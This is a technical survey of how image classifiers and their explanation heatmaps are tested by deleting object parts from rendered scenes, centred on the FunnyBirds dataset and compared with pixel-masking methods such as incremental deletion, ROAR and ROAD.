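# Removing Object Parts in Rendered Images to Test Image Classifiers and Their Explanations

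## Removing a part instead of masking pixels

Part removal is a way to test which parts of an object an image classifier relies on. A researcher builds the object as a 3D scene, renders an image of it, removes one part, renders the scene again and compares the classifier's outputs for the two images. The same comparison can also be used to check explanations, which are heatmaps and other summaries meant to show what a classifier based its decision on. Researchers developed the method in response to problems with an older and easier test, covering up pixels in a finished photograph.

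### Classifiers and attribution maps

An image classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and returns one score for every class on a fixed list, for example fifty species of bird. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all of them,

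$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of class *c*. Logits of 6, 4 and 1 for three species become probabilities of roughly 88%, 12% and under 1%. Logits of 5, 3 and 0 give exactly the same probabilities, so a change to the image that lowers all three scores equally is invisible once softmax has done its work. A test that tracks probabilities and a test that tracks logits can therefore disagree about how much a change mattered.

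An attribution map explains a single decision by giving each pixel a score for its importance to the output. It is usually displayed as a heatmap over the image. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, which measure how fast a class score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Others alter the image many times and record how the output changes. The maps look persuasive, which can mislead people. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a handwritten 3. The blank paper at its left, where an 8 would have strokes, is strong evidence that the digit is a 3, so a map that marks this blank area may be right. A map may therefore be useless even if it neatly covers the digit.

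Such maps can't be checked against a known correct answer. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out that anyone who already knew what was important to the model would have no need to estimate it. Researchers can inspect every weight of a trained network, but the widely used ResNet-50 has about 26 million of them, and a complete list explains nothing to a human reader. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) describe the exact causal structure as the model itself, which is too complex to comprehend, so any explanation has to simplify. Researchers can, however, intervene by deliberately changing one factor of an image while keeping everything else fixed. The model's output before and after the intervention is a fact about the model that an explanation should match.

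Suppose a classifier gives a rendered cartoon bird with a hooked beak a logit of 9 for the correct species. Someone then deletes the beak and renders the scene again with the same camera, light and background objects, so the pixels the beak covered now show whatever was behind it. If the logit falls to 6, removing the beak caused the three-point drop, because nothing else in the scene changed. If removing the tail instead lowers the logit by only 0.2, an explanation that ranks the tail above the beak is wrong about this model and this image. Hesse and colleagues built FunnyBirds, a dataset of rendered birds with five removable parts, around this comparison.

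A photograph consists only of pixels, with no underlying scene to edit and render again, so people usually paint over a part instead of removing it.

### Deleting pixels in order of importance

Samek and colleagues worked out the form of this test that most later studies follow, now known as incremental deletion. They start from a heatmap and rank small regions of the image by their scores, most relevant first. They overwrite the top-ranked region, a square of 9 × 9 pixels, with random colour values, run the classifier on the altered image and record the score for the class it originally predicted. Leaving that square as it is, they overwrite the second, record the score again, and go on like this for 100 steps. Each square covers 0.157% of the image, so by the end 15.7% of it is noise. The summary figure is the area over the resulting curve,

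$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after *k* replacements, *f* is the class score, *L* is the number of steps and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A ranking that puts the pixels that matter at the front makes the score drop early and earns a large AOPC.

The study compared three heatmap methods on 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections, with a random order of squares as the control. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored best on all three collections. The gradient-based maps scored below the random order on SUN397, although with the same classifier they did better, at least initially, on the collection that supplied its training images. The study attributed the low score to the SUN397 images lying outside the data on which the classifier was trained. Later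 discussion of the test centered on the same problem, but with the noise painted over the photographs rather than the photographs themselves.

Incremental deletion is still commonly used. *FRInGe* (2026) replaces pixels with a local blur and tracks the softmax probability, while the deletion score that *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes sets them to zero. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce maps that do well on both deletion and the reverse test, insertion, which restores pixels in order of importance. Because the network is trained to do well on these tests, any flaw in them passes into the maps.

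### Two reasons why the output falls

When the class score drops after a deletion, the deleted pixels may have carried information that the model used. The drop may also come from domain shift, a difference between test and training images that can change a model's output by itself. The deletion curve combines the two effects and can't show how much each contributed.

Hooker and colleagues showed how large the second component can be. They took a ResNet-50 that classified 76.68% of test images correctly on ImageNet, a collection of well over a million labelled photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant value. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. On a deletion curve, this drop would look like a great success, even though pixels chosen at random reveal nothing about which ones matter. They then trained new networks from scratch on images masked in the same way, and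 these reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had survived the masking, but the original network could not use it in that form. Domain shift may not account for the whole 63-point gap, since the new networks may have learned cues that the original never relied on, but the gap is strong evidence that deletion measures more than lost information.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) examined where predictions go when they leave the correct class, and named the distortion missingness bias. The researchers divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and removed the patches step by step, in random order, most salient first or least salient first. They tested a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S. The ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole pixel grid and needs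 a value at every position, so they painted the removed patches black. A vision transformer first cuts the image into patches and converts each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the researchers could leave out the tokens of the removed patches instead of painting the patches black.

With half of the patches blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes unrelated to the photographs, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Scattered black squares can resemble a crossword, and the network seemed to respond more to the pattern of the mask than to the visible parts of the picture. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. The team also used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure how close each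 new prediction was to the old one. By this measure, the ResNet's predictions had become largely irrelevant to the image by the time 25% of it was black. ViT-S's predictions stayed spread over the classes about as evenly as before, and often remained the same with large parts of the image missing. When they did change, the new class tended to be similar in meaning to the old one. In one example, ViT-S's prediction changed from flatworm to sea slug, while the ResNet's answers included jigsaw puzzle and cliff dwelling.

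The main comparison changes both the architecture and the deletion method. An appendix experiment separated their effects by painting patches black for ViT-S too. The transformer was still much less affected than the ResNet, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Other fill colours did not help the ResNet. Blurring helped somewhat, but it does not really remove anything, since a viewer could still roughly make out what a fully blurred image showed.

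LIME explains a prediction by switching image regions off at random many times and fitting a simple linear model to the outputs. Jain and colleagues deleted the top-ranked regions from images and counted how often a ResNet's prediction flipped. They compared a random ranking with LIME rankings for that ResNet, for a second ResNet that differed only in its random starting point, and for the transformer. All four rankings flipped predictions at roughly the same rate. This is the most damaging result for the testing of explanations, because a test that scores an explanation of the right model no better than a random ranking can't be used to choose between explanations. On ViT-S with dropped tokens, the LIME ranking for that model flipped predictions more often than the others, as it should.

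These networks date from 2022 or earlier, but the problem persists. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a ViT-B/16, a larger transformer, that correctly labels a brain scan "tumor" but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas and the tumour is still visible. This does not contradict the earlier result, because they painted patches black instead of dropping tokens, but it shows that using a transformer does not in itself prevent the problem. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on clean and on masked images. Their remedy leaves the network unchanged. It multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each, with both fitted so that the prediction on a masked copy agrees with the prediction on the clean image. This takes little compute and, in their tests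 on medical data, is competitive with more demanding remedies. However, the correction is fitted to the clean prediction even for copies in which the mask covers the tumour, so when it is used to measure the effect of a removal, it may also shrink effects that are real.

Choosing a better fill does not seem to solve the problem either. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the fills that remove information most effectively also push images away from the training data fastest, and that generated fills did not resolve this trade-off. Dropping tokens remains attractive where the architecture allows it, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses it for this reason. Other work still uses masking but warns of its effects. For example, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) masks 12.5% of the image regions at a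 time and notes that this can introduce distribution shift.

### Retraining on masked images

Masked images can be a problem because the network wasn't trained on them. Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which trains new networks on masked images. For every image in the training and test sets, they compute an attribution map and replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour. They then train five networks on each altered dataset, each from a random start, to reduce the effect of chance, and measure their accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the better the maps identified the informative pixels.

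They tested 18 attribution methods this way on three photograph collections. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, three standard methods, did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, two variants that combine many noisy copies of a map, clearly beat the random ranking.

ROAR removes much of the domain shift, but it no longer tests the network that the maps describe. The ROAR paper concedes this, and its toy example shows why it matters. The data had 16 inputs, only four of which carried any signal about the label, and the inputs were ranked in the worst possible way, with the 12 signal-free ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as inputs were deleted, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone, which the paper counts as a success for ROAR. But all 16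 inputs also share a noise term, and the best linear fit puts weight on the 12 signal-free ones because they help to cancel it, so the original model did depend on them. Retraining shows that a model *could* be accurate without those inputs, which is a fact about the data. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2024) also questions ROAR's fairness, because every attribution method produces its own masks and hence its own retrained networks, so no two methods are tested on the same model.

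The other weakness is class information leakage, in which the shape or position of a mask reveals the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) describes this problem. Suppose the two classes are "object on the left" and "object on the right", and an attribution method finds the object perfectly. Masking replaces the object with a grey area on the same side. A retrained network can still classify every image correctly from the position of the grey area, so ROAR scores the method as if it had found nothing important.

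Rong and colleagues make it exact with mutual information, written *I*, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. For the class *C*, the mask *M* and the masked image *x′*,

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side is what ROAR effectively measures, the class information available to the retrained network. The first term on the right is what it should measure, the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask alone. The third offsets the second to the extent that the mask cannot be recovered from the masked image. It is zero when the mask can be recovered exactly, as with a fill colour that occurs nowhere else. In the left-or-right example with equally common classes, the pixels contribute 0 bits, the mask 1 bit and the offset 0, so the network has the full 1 bit it needs. The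 error particularly affects the scores of good maps, because a mask made from a map that follows the object closely also shows the object's outline. This may account for some of the poor scores of standard methods under ROAR.

Their own test, ROAD, fills the gaps with interpolated values plus noise to make the mask hard to detect. It also skips the retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%. Other papers have used ROAD, including *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), which adds it as a check on ordinary deletion scores because of the leakage. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a text revised for a 2026 workshop, reports that ROAR and ROAD both favour blurry attribution maps, and it lists many studies that have relied on ROAR.

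### What re-rendering offers instead

Hesse and colleagues claim three advantages for removing parts from a rendered scene. One is that people reason in terms of parts, not squares of 9 × 9 pixels. They recognise a flamingo by its curved beak and pink wings, and would give those as their reasons if asked. A person can therefore understand and dispute a result such as "the beak matters more than the tail". However, the test can't show which areas within a part matter, such as the tip of the beak or its base.

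Rendering also helps to avoid domain shift. A renderer can produce any number of birds without beaks or tails for the training set, so the test uses kinds of images that the classifier was trained on. ROAR also aligns training and test images, but its masks come from the explanations under test. Here the choice of missing parts does not depend on any explanation, so a single trained model can serve for all of them. There is also no mask to leak information about the removed part. A black patch painted along the edge of a hooked beak would still be hooked, whereas the re-rendered image shows the bird's face and the background where the beak was. In their 2024 paper, Hesse and colleagues credit FunnyBirds with both properties and criticize it only for lacking natural images. They are judging their own work, but the reasoning holds, provided that training really does make incomplete birds ordinary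 inputs for the model.

Finally, using parts allows different types of explanation to be scored on the same scale. Pixel deletion needs a ranking of pixels, which some explanations do not supply. A prototype network, for example, explains its answer by matching a patch of the image to a similar patch stored from training. Hesse and colleagues handle each type with an interface function, a rule that turns an explanation into importance scores for the parts or a list of important parts. For an attribution map, the rule can simply add up the scores of all pixels that belong to the beak. They admit that there may be no single correct way to write such a rule and that comparisons between types are "not absolutely fair". If an explanation scores poorly, we cannot tell from the score alone whether the explanation or the rule is at fault.

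## Building images whose parts can be removed

A beak can be deleted from a scene only if it is a separate object. Hesse and colleagues therefore built every bird in FunnyBirds from separate parts. They modelled the parts, combined them into invented species, placed each bird in a scene, rendered the image and recorded which pixels belonged to which part. Their choices in these steps affect how one can interpret a drop in a classifier's output after a part is removed.

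### Choosing the parts and defining the species

Hesse and colleagues modeled their dataset on CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species that researchers often use to test explanation methods. Because all its classes are birds, a classifier has to rely on details to tell them apart.

They divided the bird as finely as they could while requiring each part to have an existing one-word name and to join the body directly. The naming requirement rules out pieces such as the lower edge of a wing, which few people would give as their reason for recognising a bird. The second requirement ensures that removing a part leaves nothing floating. If legs and claws were separate parts, for instance, deleting the legs would leave the claws in mid-air, and the classifier might react to the floating claws instead of the missing legs. The body itself is never removed. This left five removable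 parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail.

Because both wings form one part, removing them can't show whether the classifier uses the left or the right one. The versions of a part differ in shape, colour or both, but removing a part takes away its shape and colour together. To learn which of them mattered, a researcher would have to replace the wings with a pair of the same shape in another colour.

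Hesse and colleagues modelled the parts by hand in Blender, a 3D modelling program. They made 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings. A species is a choice of one version of each part, which gives

$$4 \times 3 \times 4 \times 9 \times 6 = 2592$$

possible species. They drew 50 of these at random as the classes. To make an individual bird, they start from a neutral body and add the five versions that define its species.

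The test depends on every FunnyBirds species having all five parts, so that removing a part never turns a bird into a complete bird of another species. Suppose one species had a red tail and another was identical but had no tail. Deleting the tail from a red-tailed bird would then produce a complete bird of the tailless species. A good classifier would change its answer because the right answer had changed, and the drop in the logit would reflect both the change of label and the importance of the tail.

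A bird with parts removed may fit more than one class. *What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026), which examined how reliably classifiers identify the parts of these birds, gives two examples. Classes 10 and 24 differ only in their wings, and a class 3 bird also fits class 22 once its tail is removed. Each of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts has 21 others that differ from it in exactly one part, so 50 classes drawn at random should contain about ten such pairs on average.

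Some bird species differ from another species in only one part. The rest can be identified from any four of their parts, so a classifier that normally uses the beak may still classify them well without it. A small drop after a removal can therefore mean either that the classifier ignores the part or that the remaining parts make up for its absence.

### Varying and rendering the scene

Hesse and colleagues vary the viewpoint and lighting at random and place random objects in the background. If every bird stood in the same position in front of the same camera, the tail would always cover the same pixels, and a classifier could learn to check the colour at one spot without learning anything about tails. The background objects also make the images a better test of explanations, because an attribution map can wrongly mark something that isn't part of the bird. Like the bird's parts, they are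 separate objects, so a researcher can delete them one at a time to see whether the classifier's output depends on them.

Hesse and colleagues render the scenes with Three.js, a JavaScript library for 3D graphics. They use toon shading, which colours surfaces in a few flat tones, as in a cartoon, and a point light that adds shadows and some depth. They also tried textured parts and real photographs as backgrounds, but kept the simpler look. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, each 256 × 256 pixels. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) mention 5,000 test images in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, but this seems to be a slip. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) gives 500, as the original paper does.

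Hesse and colleagues released the rendering code in October 2023 along with the finished images, which take up about 1.6 GB. Other researchers can therefore make changes to the scenes beyond the removals included in the download.

The dataset also includes masks that show exactly which pixels belong to each part. For photographs, people usually have to supply this information by hand. *Personalized Interpretability* notes that CUB-200-2011 marks 15 body parts with single points and has no outlines. A renderer can produce exact outlines with almost no extra work. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) render each scene a second time with the lights off and a different colour for each object. No shading alters the colours, so all pixels of one colour belong to one object. The interface function for attribution maps relies on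 masks like these, and researchers can also use them to check whether a network's prototypes stay on the same part from one bird to the next.

### When a removal changes too little or too much

A random viewpoint sometimes hides a part. In a view from behind, the body may cover the beak completely. The beak's mask is then empty, and rendering the scene without the beak gives the same image, apart from any shadow it cast. The measured effect of zero is correct for that image, but it doesn't mean that the classifier ignores beaks in general. Averaging over all images will make an often-hidden part look less important than it is when visible. To avoid this, researchers can use the masks to average only over the images in which the part can be seen.

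Parts are hidden from view often enough to affect classification. Ngo and colleagues report that even a classifier that recognized every visible part would name the right species only 96% of the time on complete birds. The errors presumably come from views in which the visible parts fit several species.

Removing a part leaves the rest of the scene fixed, but it can also change the rest of the image by revealing what the part had covered. Taking away the wings exposes the sides of the body and sometimes a piece of the tail or a foot. If more of the tail becomes visible, the change in the logit reflects both the missing wings and the extra tail, and the logit might even rise. A researcher can find the affected images by comparing the masks of the other parts before and after the removal. The bare sides of the body may never be visible in complete birds, which is one reason to include incomplete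 birds in the training set.

Shadows cause a similar problem. If a wing casts a shadow on the body, deleting the wing brightens pixels outside the wing's mask. If a classifier used the outline of that shadow, an attribution map that marked the shadow would be right, but a score based on the wing's mask would not count the shadow pixels as correct. This probably affects few pixels with flat cartoon shading, but it could affect many in a more realistic rendering with soft shadows and reflections. Keeping the shadow after deleting the wing would be worse, because nothing in the image would cast it.

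### Checking the finished dataset

Hesse and colleagues report that a human expert classified 97.4% of the test images correctly, which corresponds to 13 errors in 500 images. A much lower figure would have meant that the images did not contain enough information, for instance because two tails looked too much alike or the viewpoint hid too many parts. It would then have been unclear whether a classifier's mistakes were due to the classifier or the images. One expert can't represent viewers in general, but the check only had to show that the task is solvable. The expert's error rate is also roughly what one would expect from the 96% for a perfect reader of parts, although the two figures come from different sets of images.

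Hesse and colleagues also checked whether a classifier could identify the species from the background. When they removed all five parts from the birds, classification accuracy was no better than random guessing, which is 2% for 50 equally common species. Higher accuracy would have meant that something other than the parts indicated the species. If trees appeared more often behind one species than behind the others, for example, a classifier could have learned to use the trees, and removing parts from that species would have had misleadingly small effects. Because the neutral body remains in these images, the check also covers the body and its position. A trained classifier can still react to background objects that carry no information about the species, so deleting those objects from images of complete birds is still worthwhile.

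Hesse and colleagues also tested whether 500 test images are enough by repeating the evaluation on 2,500. For six combinations of a classifier and an explanation method, the overall score changed by at most 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. A large change would have meant that the ranking of methods depended on which birds were in the test set. The components of the overall score were less stable. One changed by 0.106, so a small difference between two methods on a single component is weak evidence that one is better. They kept the smaller set because slow explanation methods would need around 50 hours of computing on the larger one.

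### Marking the relevant region or removing it

Other datasets give researchers control over what an image contains, but most only mark the region that a correct explanation should highlight. Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017) built an early example, an8Flower, for *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*. They started from a ready-made 3D model of a plant, changed one feature to create each class and rendered every class from 40 viewpoints. In one version, the colour of the flower defines six classes. A second version has twelve classes because the six colours can appear on either the flower or the stem. In a third, balls on the flower or thorns on the stem distinguish two classes. Because they know which feature separates the classes, they can store a mask of it and measure how well a heatmap overlaps with the mask.

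This works because the flower's colour is the only difference between the classes, so an accurate classifier must have used it. In FunnyBirds, several combinations of parts are usually each sufficient to identify a bird. High accuracy therefore doesn't reveal which of them the classifier uses, and neither can a mask drawn in advance. Finding out requires intervening on the image, for example by removing parts.

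Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, also rely on a single useful feature, but they study finer detail than whole parts. Each image contains a circle, square or triangle, filled or empty, with a random colour, size, rotation and position, against a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes use the same range of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds do not appear in training. The classifiers reach about 99% accuracy on the test images, so Domeniconi and colleagues assume that the pixels of the shape are the correct explanation.

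The accuracy is good evidence that the classifiers use the shape and not the background, but weaker evidence that they use exactly the marked pixels. An empty circle differs from a filled one because its middle is blank, so a map that marks the middle may be correct, just as a map that marks the blank paper beside a handwritten 3 may be correct. If the mask covers only the circle's outline, a map that marks the middle will score lower.

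In Arras and colleagues' CLEVR-XAI dataset, the relevant region of an image depends on the question asked about it. The dataset has 10,000 rendered scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple objects that differ in shape, size, colour and material. The question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" makes the sphere relevant, but another question about the same image can make a different object relevant. An explanation that only marks whatever stands out will therefore fail. Each of the 39,761 simple questions concerns one object. Another 100,000 questions involve steps such as counting and comparing. Arras and colleagues found no unique way to define the relevant objects for these questions, so they supply several masks based on different assumptions.

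They leave the images unmodified to avoid domain shift, so they never observe how much the answer depends on the sphere.

*FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) is closer to FunnyBirds because it lets researchers change an image and see whether the prediction changes. Its program draws abstract grey versions of lung nodules, small growths that radiologists rate for malignancy. Each nodule has six attributes. Roundness, spiculation (spikes along the edge), edge sharpness, size and brightness range from 1 to 5, and internal structure is either absent or present. The designer also chooses the rule that determines the class from these attributes. To change one attribute, Gallée and colleagues redraw the nodule with the same random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices, so that everything else stays the same.

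| Dataset | What its designers can vary | What is known about each image | What a test can take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunnyBirds | Parts, background objects, light, viewpoint | A mask for every part | Any part or background object |
| an8Flower | Colour and place of the class feature, balls or thorns, viewpoint | A mask of the class feature | Nothing; the test compares masks |
| CLEVR-XAI | Objects, their attributes, the question | Masks of the objects relevant to the question | Nothing; the test compares masks |
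| Shapes of Domeniconi and colleagues | Shape, colour, size, rotation, position, background | A mask of the shape | Nothing; the test compares masks |
| FunnyNodules | Six attributes and the class rule | All attribute values and a mask for every attribute | Internal structure, and spikes at the lowest setting |

Most attributes of a nodule can't be removed, because every nodule has some size and brightness. The intervention has to replace one value with another, and the result depends on both. Gallée and colleagues compare the two ends of the scale. When they raised spiculation from 1 to 5, the class predicted by HierViT, a vision transformer that also predicts the attributes, rose by 1.628 on average, while the correct rise under their rule was 1.4. FunnyBirds has no correct amount of change, because classifiers can use its parts in different ways and still name every species correctly.

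Their rule also makes the effect of shape depend on internal structure. An oval shape raises the class of a nodule without internal structure and lowers the class of a nodule that has it. The models they tested learned this relationship correctly only for nodules without internal structure. Gallée and colleagues caution that such results do not transfer directly to real nodules, because the attributes are not medically complete or valid. Varying roundness only in nodules without internal structure would have missed the models' error, and removing single parts from complete birds can miss combined effects in the same way.

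## Training a classifier to accept incomplete objects

Even a cleanly re-rendered bird without a beak is an unusual image for a classifier trained only on complete birds. The classifier's output may change because the image is unusual, as well as because the information from the beak is missing. Hesse and colleagues therefore included incomplete birds in the training data of every network they tested.

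### Why unfamiliar images are a problem

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, examined this problem in text classifiers. They found the usual complaint, that a drop may come from lost information or from domain shift, too weak. For a single trained model, they argue, replacing part of the input clearly caused the drop. The trouble is that people expect a statement about importance to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike that data, the output depends heavily on other factors, such as the random starting weights and the designer's choice of settings.

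They give the example of BERT, a language model, trained to label single words as positive or negative. To measure how important a word is, a researcher replaces it with a special placeholder. The model's output for the placeholder then determines every result. But the placeholder never appeared in the training data, so the model could not learn a sensible output for it. An image of a bird without a beak is a milder case because most of it is familiar. Even so, two networks that classify complete birds equally well could respond differently to a face without a beak for reasons that have little to do with how they use beaks.

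Hase and colleagues solve this by adding altered inputs to the training data. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy with the original label that keeps only 5% to 50% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), chosen at random. This made the models much more robust to missing words but lowered their accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Hesse and colleagues cite this work and apply the same idea to bird parts.

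### Removing parts from the training images

Hesse and colleagues alter half of the training images. For each of these images, they choose a number from 0 to 5 and remove that many parts at random. They then count every species that has all the remaining parts as a correct answer.

If the six possible numbers of removed parts are equally likely, each applies to a twelfth of the 50,000 training images, or about 4,170. Roughly 830 images would then lack only the beak, about 17 for each species. About 58% of all images would still show complete birds, so these remain ordinary inputs. Some training images lack more than one part because some tests of explanations delete several parts at once.

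Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth take networks already trained on ImageNet and continue training them on FunnyBirds. According to *FunnyBirds Framework* (2023), the instructions for their evaluation code, users first replace the network's last layer with one that has 50 outputs. The team trained ResNet-50 for 120 passes through the training images and cut the step size of the weight updates to a tenth after the first 60. They trained VGG16 and ViT-B/16 on the same schedule with smaller steps.

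### The target for an incomplete bird

Classifiers usually learn by reducing the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. An incomplete bird can have several correct classes, so Hesse and colleagues take the average over all of them:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{c \in V} \ln p_c,$$

where *V* is the set of valid classes, |*V*| is their number and $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to class *c*. For a complete bird, *V* contains one species and the formula is the ordinary cross-entropy. It approaches 0 as the probability of that species approaches 1.

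Suppose three species remain valid. Their probabilities can add up to at most 1, so their product is highest, and the loss lowest, when each is 1/3. The loss is then ln 3, or about 1.10. A network that gave one of them 98% and the other two 1% each would have a loss of 3.08, even though its first choice was valid. With all five parts removed, every species is valid, so the ideal output is 2% for each and the lowest possible loss is ln 50, or about 3.91, which would be a very poor result for a complete bird.

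Hesse and colleagues could have kept the original species as the only correct label, as Hase and colleagues did with their texts. If a beakless bird fits two equally common species, half of such images would carry each label, so the best output would still be 50% for each. But a network can memorize the labels of individual training images, for instance from the arrangement of the background objects, and become confident in answers that the visible parts do not support. Listing all valid species for every image removes the advantage of memorizing.

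The valid species depend on which parts are in the scene, including parts the camera can't see. If a bird has lost its tail and its body hides its beak, only one species may count as correct even though the visible parts fit two. A network can't reliably reach the lowest loss on such images. The figures above also don't apply to the B-cos network, one of the models Hesse and colleagues tested, because they trained it with a different loss, binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

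### How often one removal leaves the species open

After a single removal there is usually still only one valid species. Consider a bird that loses its tail. FunnyBirds has nine tails, so eight other combinations of parts share the bird's beak, eyes, feet and wings. Apart from the bird's own species there are 2,591 possible combinations, and 49 of them are classes. If Hesse and colleagues drew the classes at random, the expected number of other classes that fit the tailless bird is

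$$\frac{49 \times 8}{2591} \approx 0.15.$$

The same calculation for each part gives:

| Part removed | Other versions of the part | Expected number of other valid classes |
|---|---|---|
| Tail | 8 | 0.15 |
| Wings | 5 | 0.09 |
| Beak | 3 | 0.06 |
| Feet | 3 | 0.06 |
| Eyes | 2 | 0.04 |

A bird without its tail has about an 86% chance of still fitting only one class, and a bird without its eyes has about a 96% chance. Averaged over the possible choices of parts, the expected number of other valid classes rises from about 0.5 after two removals to 2.3 after three and 11 after four. These are averages over random draws, and the 50 species that Hesse and colleagues drew may be somewhat more or less alike. Anyone with the list of each species' parts can compute the exact counts.

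An ideal network could therefore stay fully confident after most single removals, but the training doesn't stop the logit of the correct species from falling. Suppose that logit drops from 15 to 11 when the tail is removed, while the logits of the other 49 species stay at 0. The probability of the correct species remains above 99.9%, so the training loss hardly changes, yet the tail has a part effect of four points. Another network could reach the same loss with a part effect of zero. The measured effects therefore show how a particular network uses the parts, and they can't be worked out from the task.

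The rare ambiguous cases don't determine the size of the effect either. When two species fit, the ideal probability of the original species falls from 100% to 50%. The network can achieve this by raising the second species' logit to match the original's, without lowering the original's.

### A test of a different model

The drawback of this training is that the results apply only to networks trained in this way. Hase and colleagues write that if the altered inputs had been part of the training data, "we would be talking about a different model". Someone who wants to know whether an existing bird classifier uses beaks can't find out by training a new one on beakless birds. Continuing to train the existing classifier doesn't fully avoid the problem, because this also changes its weights. In their 2024 work on photographs, Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that a similar step, fine-tuning on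 images with deleted patches, may alter a model's behaviour.

The training may also change what the test measures. A network that sees only complete birds gains little from learning about eyes. If it ignored them and used the other four parts perfectly, it would confuse only the few species that differ in nothing but their eyes, and would lose about 2% of its accuracy. When the tail and wings are removed, a network that uses only the beak and feet would be left with about three other species that fit, on average, whereas one that also uses the eyes would be left with about one. On images where only the eyes remain, the network has to use them to identify the species. Training on incomplete birds therefore encourages a network to learn every part, including parts it could otherwise neglect.

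A network trained in this way probably relies on more parts than an ordinary one. Removing any single part might then have less effect, because the network has learned to classify the object from the remaining parts. Nobody has established the size of any such effect for FunnyBirds, since Hesse and colleagues report no network trained only on complete birds.

Comparing part effects in two such networks would be inconclusive, because the network without removal training would also respond to the oddity of incomplete birds. Replacing parts instead of removing them would make the comparison fairer. A researcher could give a bird a different beak and measure how much the logit of its original species falls in each network. Both networks would then receive an image of a bird with all five parts, although the combination might not belong to any of the 50 species. The released rendering code makes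 this experiment possible.

Hesse and colleagues respond to a broader version of this objection. They accept that FunnyBirds does not fully represent natural images and compare it to controlled laboratory research. They argue that it remains valuable as long as explanation methods struggle to explain even models trained on this controlled dataset, and they recommend using it alongside tests on natural images.

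Training a classifier on incomplete objects is a good approach for finding faults in explanation methods. A method such as Integrated Gradients is supposed to work on any suitable network, whatever images the network was trained on, so ranking the parts wrongly for a network trained on incomplete birds still counts as a fault. A good score is less informative, because the method might do worse on a network that relies heavily on one or two parts. The approach also does not show what an existing classifier relies on.

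The training only benefits the images used to measure the part effects. LIME, for example, relies on images with regions switched off, which still look unlike anything in the FunnyBirds training set. A low score for LIME may therefore reflect the network's response to these unfamiliar images, which is a legitimate weakness of LIME.

The objection is much weaker if people will actually use the network trained on incomplete objects. Hase and colleagues present this as an advantage of their approach over an earlier proposal, which trains a separate model just for evaluation. A separate model may handle incomplete inputs well but reveal little about the model people use.

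Researchers often reuse the networks that Hesse and colleagues released. For example, *OMENN* (2024) presents a method for explaining a network with a single matrix and applies it to the released VGG16 and ViT-B/16. Reusing these networks saves computation and lets researchers compare methods on identical networks, but it makes the results depend on the peculiarities of a few training runs.

### Checking the trained network

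Before measuring the effect of removing parts, a researcher should check that the network still classifies complete birds well. The models of Hesse and colleagues reached accuracies between 94% and 100% on the 500 test images. Their ResNet-50 made one error, compared with the human expert's 13. On the larger set of 2,500 images, its accuracy was about 1.2 percentage points lower. To tell whether training on incomplete birds lowers accuracy on complete ones, one would also need to test the same architecture trained only on complete birds.

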